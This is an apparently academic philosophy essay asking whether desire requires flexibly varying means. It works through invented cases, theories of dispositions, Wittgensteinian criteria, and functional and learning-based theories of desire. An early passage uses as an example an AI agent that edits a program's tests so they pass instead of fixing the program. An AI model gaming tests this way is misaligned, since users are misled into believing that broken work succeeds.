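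Suppose the agent needs a piece of software and the download fails. The error message becomes part of the model's next input, and the agent looks for a copy on the disk. If there isn't one, it writes the missing code itself. The function from the agent's input to its act is as fixed as the junction program's policy, but the agent's acts vary with its input, much as Janet's acts would vary with her beliefs about where to find a mango. Freezing the model's weights therefore doesn't stop the agent from trying different means to the same end.

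The junction program kept turning right because its input at the junction didn't show that the lever had changed. The CoinRun agent could see the coin, but the coin's position had never mattered in training. A fixed policy can therefore support flexible pursuit only if its input includes new information about the means and it has been trained to use that information.

Varied means are also poor evidence of a single desire unless the goal stays the same. *Position* (2025) argues against treating language agents as normal agents and claims that their failings undermine their identity, persistence and consistency. It recommends measuring these properties before, during and after deployment. If an agent started by repairing a program and drifted into rewriting the program's instruction manual, its resourcefulness would not show that it had wanted the program to work.

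Even a stable goal may not be the one the user had in mind. Suppose the agent must make a program pass a set of tests and, after several repairs fail, it edits the tests so that the program passes. It has found a new way to pass the tests without producing a working program. As with the coin and the end of the level, the user can distinguish the two goals by setting tasks where they require different actions. If the agent repaired the program even when editing the tests was easier, and tried another repair whenever one failed, it would satisfy the flexibility criterion for the goal of producing a working program. This would not answer Butlin's questions about how the agent acquired that goal and how it fits with any others the agent has.

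## Do the cases refute the flexibility criterion, or show that it is graded and defeasible?

Victor is on a station platform and badly wants a cigarette. The vending machine has swallowed his coins, and he has read the out-of-order sign on it. He has twenty minutes until his train and knows that the kiosk behind him sells his brand, but he puts in another coin, and then another. He can't concentrate on his newspaper, and if the machine did drop a packet, he would open it with great relief.

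Victor is invented, and the studies of habit, addiction and compulsion offer no clear example of such a person. But a counterexample to the flexibility criterion would have to look something like him, and the argument from his case is short:

1. If the flexibility criterion is true, anyone who wants an outcome would use different means to it as circumstances changed.
2. Victor wants a cigarette.
3. Victor would not use different means, although he knows that his usual one has failed and that another is available.
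4. So the flexibility criterion is false.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the criterion has to deny that Victor wants a cigarette, show that his behaviour is flexible, or replace the criterion with a weaker one. Replacing it concedes that the argument refutes the original. Victor is invented, but the criterion is a claim about what desire is, and a coherent imaginary case can refute such a claim.

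### Rejecting a premise

A defender of the flexibility criterion who says that Victor doesn't want a cigarette, and is merely feeding coins into a machine, needs some reason other than that he won't go to the kiosk. Otherwise the defender is assuming the criterion that the case is meant to test.

Pineda-Oliva argues that habits are too rigid to be desires. He thinks whether to call both habits and desires motivational states is a matter of terminology, and he suggests renaming his view the "functional-motivational" theory. The argument is reasonable for his boyhood pacing, since nothing else suggests that he wanted to pace. But Victor's state produces craving, distraction and relief, and its lack of flexibility would be our only reason for not calling it a desire. The criterion would then be little more than a decision about how to use the word "desire".

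There are better reasons for denying a desire. One is that the agent doesn't take the thing when it is available, as when the overtrained rats left the spoiled pellets uneaten. Pineda-Oliva's theory suggests another test, because he holds that a desire ends when the person believes they have what they wanted. If Victor kept putting coins in the machine with a full packet in his hand, we could conclude that he wasn't doing it because he wanted a cigarette.

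A defender of the criterion might instead look for flexibility that the story leaves out. If Victor would take a cigarette from a stranger who held one out, he has a second way of getting one, and only his buying is rigid. If he is panicking about his train and would walk to the kiosk once he calmed down, the panic masks a disposition that he still has. To keep Victor as a counterexample, an opponent has to stipulate that he would ignore the stranger and would not walk to the kiosk even when calm.

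The more the opponent rules out, the less obvious it is that Victor wants a cigarette. If he refuses one so that he can keep pushing coins into a slot, he starts to look as if he wants to push the coins, or can't help doing it. This gives the criterion some support, since it suggests that we were assuming he was flexible when we agreed that he wanted to smoke. The support isn't decisive, though, because he might look at the stranger's cigarette with obvious longing and say afterwards that he had wanted it all along, and many people would believe him.

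Neither reply works for the hill animal, because it has no hidden flexibility and its rigidity is the only reason to deny that it wants water. Anyone who defends a weaker criterion will also have to address this case.

### Counting situations

The flexibility criterion depends on what an agent would do if circumstances changed, but an agent may adapt to some changes and not to others. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman describe a similar problem for dispositions in general in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). They argue that analyses of a disposition by a single "would" statement face five problems besides finks and masks, and they propose an account meant to avoid all seven. According to Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), their account is that something is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in "some suitable proportion" of C-cases.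 A C-case is one specific way for condition C to hold, such as a fall from one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness.

Two of their examples show why the proportion matters. A sturdy concrete block isn't fragile, even though it would shatter if it landed on one corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. A crystal glass that would break in every sort of fall except one is still fragile. Their account also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, which is hard to explain if fragility depends on a single statement that is either true or false.

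Nissen's man, who wants to open a door but would give up at the sight of a forbidding lock, is like the crystal glass. If he would try other means in most situations, giving up in this one doesn't show that he never wanted the door open. Victor may be similar. If he would normally send a friend for cigarettes or walk to another shop, his behaviour on the platform is an exception, and the graded criterion allows that he wants to smoke.

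We still have to decide what to count. Suppose Martin walks along the same corridor every morning and gets a coffee at the far end. We list 20 situations he might face. In 12 of them the corridor is open, and in the other 8 it is closed but he knows that the stairs lead to the coffee. If he always takes the corridor out of habit, he gets coffee in 12 situations, a score of 60%. If we instead list 20 situations in which the corridor is open only 4 times, the same habit scores 20%, although nothing about Martin has changed. A reflex that marches a man down the corridor whenever a bell rings would have the same scores as the habit if the bell rang in every situation. The table adds a third person, who finds another way in three out of four of the situations where the corridor is closed.

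| What takes the person to the coffee | Corridor open in 12 of 20 | Corridor open in 4 of 20 | Success when the corridor is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit that never leaves the corridor | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) | 0% |
| A reflex that follows the corridor | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) | 0% |
| A person who looks for another way | 18 (90%) | 16 (80%) | 75% |

The overall score mostly measures how well the building suits the agent's routine. Most animals' routines suit their surroundings, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent would do anything else. Only the situations in which the corridor is closed distinguish the flexible person from the other two, and there the scores do not depend on which list we use. So a graded version of the criterion should say that an agent wants an outcome only if it would *try* another means in a suitable proportion of the situations in which its usual means fails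 and it knows of another. Trying matters more than succeeding, because a man who runs up the stairs is no less flexible if he finds the café shut.

### Which situations, and what proportion?

This version still leaves us to choose the situations. If we list only situations inside the prisoner's cell, none offers a second means, so her score is zero out of zero. Vetter, in a later reply to Bird, says that the relevant cases should provide "maximal variation in the external circumstances", so that the proportion depends on the vase and not on where somebody keeps it. A vase in a padded box is as fragile as one on a wobbly shelf. By the same reasoning, the prisoner's list should include cells with taps and cells with two buttons, and she scores well on such a list.

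Even if we vary the external circumstances, we still have to decide which of the agent's own conditions to include. Helen drove to her old office because her mind was on a meeting. If she is distracted in half of the listed situations and always misses the new route when distracted, she scores 50%, but if we list only situations in which she is paying attention, she scores 100%. We could arguably leave distraction out because it hides her flexibility, but then the proportion no longer accounts for masks by itself, and we again have to decide which conditions are normal.

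Another way to choose is to count some situations more than others. *Context-dependence of dispositional ascriptions* proposes that people judge how strong a disposition is by adding up a thing's responses across situations, weighting each situation by its relevance. In three experiments on vulnerability, fragility, flammability and solubility, people judged a disposition to be stronger if it would show itself in actual rather than merely possible situations, in situations that somebody intended to bring about, and when the stakes were high. Suppose Martin would take the stairs in only 2 of the 8 situations in which the corridor is closed, but in those 2 he has been up all night and needs the coffee. If all 8 count equally, he scores 25%. If those 2 count five times as much as the others, he scores 10 out of 16, or about 63%. The experiments did not concern desire, and how people judge dispositions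 may differ from what dispositions are. But if people judge wanting in a similar way, two observers with different interests could watch Martin and disagree about whether he wants coffee without either being mistaken.

Vetter's main worry is the size of the proportion. She points out that Manley and Wasserman never say what a "suitable" proportion is suitable *for*. No single figure fits every case. A typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, while Manley and Wasserman's own example is a man disposed to become violent in the evening who does so on about one evening in three. If we count every situation a glass might be in, including years in a cupboard, it might break in fewer than 1%, yet it is still more fragile than a brick. Vetter argues that a proportion that can fall almost anywhere between none and all is hardly a standard.

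Her worry applies to desire, because desires often have no particular trigger. Manley and Wasserman mention a talkative man who is disposed to talk when happy or sad, in company or alone. Janet's wish for a mango is like this. If we count every situation in her week, including those in which she is asleep, at work or busy with something else, she will try to get a mango in very few of them. If we count only those in which she has time, no stronger desire gets in the way, and the nearest shop has run out, she may look elsewhere in most of them. A threshold therefore makes sense only together with a list of the situations that count.

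Chance causes a different difficulty. Suppose a plate has a 1% chance of surviving a fall, however it is dropped. On the usual account of "would" statements, the plate would break in a given type of fall only if it breaks in every one of the nearest possible courses of events, so it is never true that the plate would break. Vetter instead counts complete courses of events, in each of which the plate either breaks or doesn't. The same correction suits people, since there is always some chance that a phone call will distract Nora on her way to fetch a pan. If she tries another means in 99 courses of events out of 100, it shouldn't matter that the exception can occur under every kind of circumstance.

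Vetter's own proposal, in *Dispositions without Conditionals* (2014), drops the triggering conditions altogether. A fragile vase is simply one that can break easily. The corresponding criterion for desire would require only that the agent could easily come to try another means. This sets the same kind of threshold in every case, but a low one. If Ray wants a drink and the shop is shut, we expect him to look elsewhere, and we would not expect this if we knew only that he easily could. Vetter admits that explaining how knowledge of a thing's dispositions guides what we do is a problem for her approach.

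The graded criterion risks treating a weak desire as no desire. If Ada is only slightly thirsty, she may give up on a jammed button at once. Her score is then low because her desire is weak, and if it falls below the threshold, the criterion implies that she doesn't want water at all, when in fact she wants it a little. A defender can reply by counting only situations in which the other means is nearly effortless, but the account leaves that choice to us too.

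These choices make no difference to the hill animal. It scores zero whenever the water isn't downhill, whichever list and weights we use, so it doesn't count as wanting water on any threshold above zero. On the graded version, people in a hurry, wasps that change their routine after several repetitions, and Victor, if he is usually more sensible, can count as having the relevant desires. But a creature whose behaviour never varies still can't, just as on the original version.

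### A criterion that facts can override

The other way to weaken the criterion is to allow exceptions to it. Philosophers have argued at length about a similar idea. Interpreters of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, especially from the 1950s to the 1970s, emphasised what he called criteria. If a man clutches his leg and groans, we may say that he is in pain. We say so because learning to go by such behaviour is part of learning what "pain" means, not because somebody found that groans and pains usually go together. But we take the claim back if we find out that he is rehearsing a play.

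Wright (1984), in *Second thoughts about criteria*, lists five features that orthodox interpreters attributed to criteria. Someone who recognises that the criteria for a claim hold can have knowledge that a sceptic can't undermine. The criteria are necessarily good evidence for the claim, and so fix its content. A claim usually has several criteria. Whether they hold is a public matter. They are also defeasible, meaning that further information can always turn up that leaves the claim unjustified.

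On a defeasible version of the flexibility criterion, it is part of the concept of desire that creatures normally vary their means to what they want. If an agent wouldn't do so, that is a reason to deny that it wants the outcome, unless some further fact overrides that reason. On the view that there are usually several criteria, Victor may still want a cigarette even though he fails on flexibility, because he meets other criteria. He craves a cigarette, can't think about anything else and would be relieved to get one.

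Overriding facts need the same kind of independent evidence as masks. Suppose Victor has a brain injury that makes it very hard for him to switch from one action to another. Unlike a mask, the injury may have destroyed his flexibility, and reassuring him can't restore it. The injury is still a good reason to make an exception, for three reasons. We can detect it without looking at how he buys cigarettes, for instance by asking him to sort cards by colour and then by shape, and finding that he keeps sorting by colour. It explains his behaviour at the machine without implying that he doesn't care whether he gets a cigarette. And his other behaviour, such as his longing look at the stranger's packet, is evidence that he does care.

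"Victor is just like that about cigarettes" is not such a fact, because it only repeats that he is rigid. A defeasible criterion can also turn out to be false. If researchers found many people who craved something, had time to think, knew of an easy alternative, had no injury or fear to explain their behaviour, and still kept to one useless routine, these cases could no longer be treated as exceptions to the criterion.

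The hill animal has no injury or fear, and its rigidity is normal for its kind. Nothing overrides the presumption, so on the defeasible version it doesn't, by default, want water. But suppose again that it feels distress on dry ground and relief at the water's edge. Its feelings then count in favour of a desire and its behaviour counts against one, and the defeasible version doesn't specify how to weigh them. If the feelings outweigh the behaviour, a whole species has desires that are always rigid, which is compatible with the criterion only if such species are unusual among creatures that want things.

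This version inherits the problems of criteria in general. Wright gives reasons to doubt whether criteria can be defeasible. Their defeasibility is also in tension with the idea that knowing they hold can defeat the sceptic, since it would be odd if we could defeat the sceptic but still had to allow for information that would make us withdraw the claim. A defender of the flexibility criterion can give up on defeating sceptics, because she is trying to say what desire normally involves, not to prove that anyone has a desire.

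The philosopher John Koethe raises an objection that is harder to avoid. He argues that if Wittgenstein meant by "criteria" what most interpreters think he meant, then probably no mental state has any. On their reading, a person who displays the right behaviour is in the corresponding state, or very likely is. Flexible pursuit doesn't seem to be linked to desire this closely. The woman who kept trying different ways to visit her aunt may have done so because she thought she ought to. Koethe believes that a better interpretation of criteria gives an approximately correct account of some mental states, so his objection allows a looser connection between wanting and flexibility, but not one that guarantees much about a particular case.

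### A state with a job to do

Millikan's and Papineau's theories can account for Victor without making an exception, because they define a desire by its function rather than by what it disposes the agent to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire on such theories may fail to dispose its owner to satisfy it, as long as its function is to bring about its satisfaction. Just as a blind eye still has the function of seeing, Victor's state has the function of getting him a cigarette, though it performs that function badly.

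The functional theory also seems to imply that the hill animal has a desire. Its ancestors survived because crawling downhill when dry usually led them to water, which is why it has the routine. If the state that starts the crawling has the function of getting the animal to water, the animal wants water, however rigid its behaviour is. The theory can help determine what the animal wants, which its behaviour left open. It is more likely to want water than low ground, because low ground by itself did not help its ancestors survive. It is harder to tell whether it wants water or an end to dryness, since the two went together throughout its ancestors' history.

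On this account the flexibility criterion is false, or at most true of most creatures. But other mechanisms have functions too. Sneezing has the job of clearing the nose, so whatever sets off a sneeze would seem to be a desire for a clear nose. The encyclopedia gives another formulation, on which the systems that produce *actions* do their job by satisfying desires. This would exclude sneezes if sneezes aren't actions. A defender of this formulation would then have to explain why the hill animal's crawl is an action and a sneeze isn't. The obvious answer is that actions depend on what the agent believes about how to get things, but that makes flexibility a requirement again.

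A functional theorist could accept this and say that the function of desires is to produce whatever acts the agent's beliefs support. Flexibility would then be part of that function, but an agent could have a desire without behaving flexibly. Victor would still have a desire, because the system that produces his wanting has the function of working with his beliefs, even though it fails to do so on the platform. The hill animal would not, because nothing in it ever had that function. This seems to me the most attractive form of the theory, and it explains why we can attribute a desire to a rigid person but not to a rigid animal.

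All functional theories depend on history. Tugby points out that theorists like Nagel treat goal-directedness as a feature of a system's present state, so that even a system that came about by accident could have goals. Functional theories can't easily allow this. Suppose a freak accident assembled an exact copy of Nora. The copy would boil water in a pan when the kettle broke and knock on the neighbour's door when the gas failed, but no state of hers would have a biological function, since nothing in her past selected it. On a functional theory, she would therefore want nothing despite being as flexible as anyone, which is hard to believe given how she behaves.

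### Asking for flexibility once per creature

Perhaps the criterion should require only that a creature be flexible about something, rather than about each thing it desires. On this capacity reading, Victor's urge for a cigarette can count as a desire however rigid it is, because he takes another route when a road is closed and cooks something else when he is out of eggs. The same reading implies that the hill animal, whose whole life consists of one routine, has no desires.

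On this view, a state counts as a desire because of the kind of mind it belongs to. Victor has beliefs about kiosks and trains, and many other desires that draw on those beliefs, so it makes sense to treat his craving as another desire that happens to be inflexible. The hill animal has no such desires for its dryness to resemble.

A related animal, though, might crawl downhill when dry in exactly the same way but be very inventive about finding a mate, climbing, digging, waiting and going round obstacles. On the capacity reading, the inventive animal can count as wanting water and the hill animal cannot, although the same mechanism sends both downhill and the inventive animal's cleverness plays no part in its search for water. Tugby's definitions don't help the capacity reading, because they ascribe plasticity and persistence to a whole system only with respect to a specific outcome, and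 the inventive animal is plastic with respect to mates, not water.

The obvious repair is to require some connection between the rigid state and the rest of the creature's mind. The inventive animal might put off drinking when a mate is near, or remember later where it found water. Victor's craving distracts him from his newspaper and makes him consider missing his train. A stutter doesn't compete with a person's other aims in this way, so the repair also gives defenders of the capacity reading a reason they previously lacked to deny that the woman who stutters wants to. But not just any connection is enough, since a sneeze can interrupt almost anything and nobody wants to sneeze merely because it does. The connection that seems to matter is the agent's ability to weigh the state against other things. A creature that weighed its thirst against its other needs might well count as wanting water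 even if it had only one way of getting it.

### Flexibility as evidence only

On the learning-based theory, flexibility is not part of the nature of desire. Schroeder starts with the familiar signs of desire, including action, pleasure and certain patterns of thought and attention, and looks for a single brain structure that causes them all. He takes this structure to be the dopamine system. Action is only one of the signs, and a desire can exist without it. Similarly, people first recognised acids by their sour taste, but a substance too dangerous to taste can still be an acid.

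Fred Dretske had earlier proposed that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning, though according to the encyclopedia he did not offer a complete theory of desire. The learning-based view explains why flexibility is usually a good sign of desire. Rewards strengthen whatever the creature did just before them, so a creature that can do many things and finds water rewarding will tend to learn several ways of getting it. A creature that learns but can hardly act will not, so flexibility is a poor sign of whether it has desires.

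How strongly rigid behaviour counts against desire depends on what else the creature could have done. Suppose we think the chances are even that a wasp wants a stocked burrow. We move her cricket, and she repeats her routine. If, to use invented figures, a wasp that wanted the result would do this 30% of the time and one that didn't would do it 90% of the time, the chance that she wants it falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. The hill animal would crawl downhill whether or not it wanted water, so both figures are 100% and the chance doesn't change. Someone who treats flexibility only as evidence of desire should therefore say that the animal's rigidity is no evidence either way, and look for other evidence.

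The facts that determine whether the animal wants water depend on the theory of desire. On Schroeder's theory, it wants water only if it uses representations of water to drive learning, so an animal that learns nothing at all doesn't want water. On a pleasure-based theory, what matters is whether it would be pleased to be wet. Two people can therefore agree that flexibility is only evidence of desire and still disagree about the animal, because they disagree about what desire is.

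The evidential view also makes the concept of desire depend on what its defenders can establish about learning or pleasure. This is a particular weakness for the learning-based theory, which according to the encyclopedia has the least initial plausibility of any theory of desire, since nobody acquires the idea of wanting by hearing about reward-based learning. The same method can also lead to different theories. Carolyn Morillo also looked for the brain process behind action and settled on the same dopamine system, but concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder replies that dopamine is only one of the causes of pleasure, and the encyclopedia cites supporting evidence, including drugs that cause pleasure without acting through the reward system.

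According to the theory, Victor wants a cigarette if getting one would still teach him something, for instance by making him more likely to return to the platform where he got it. In that case, his behaviour at the machine is misleading evidence about a desire he has. A passenger who watches him put in his last coin cannot see this, and would find out more by offering him a cigarette or asking him.
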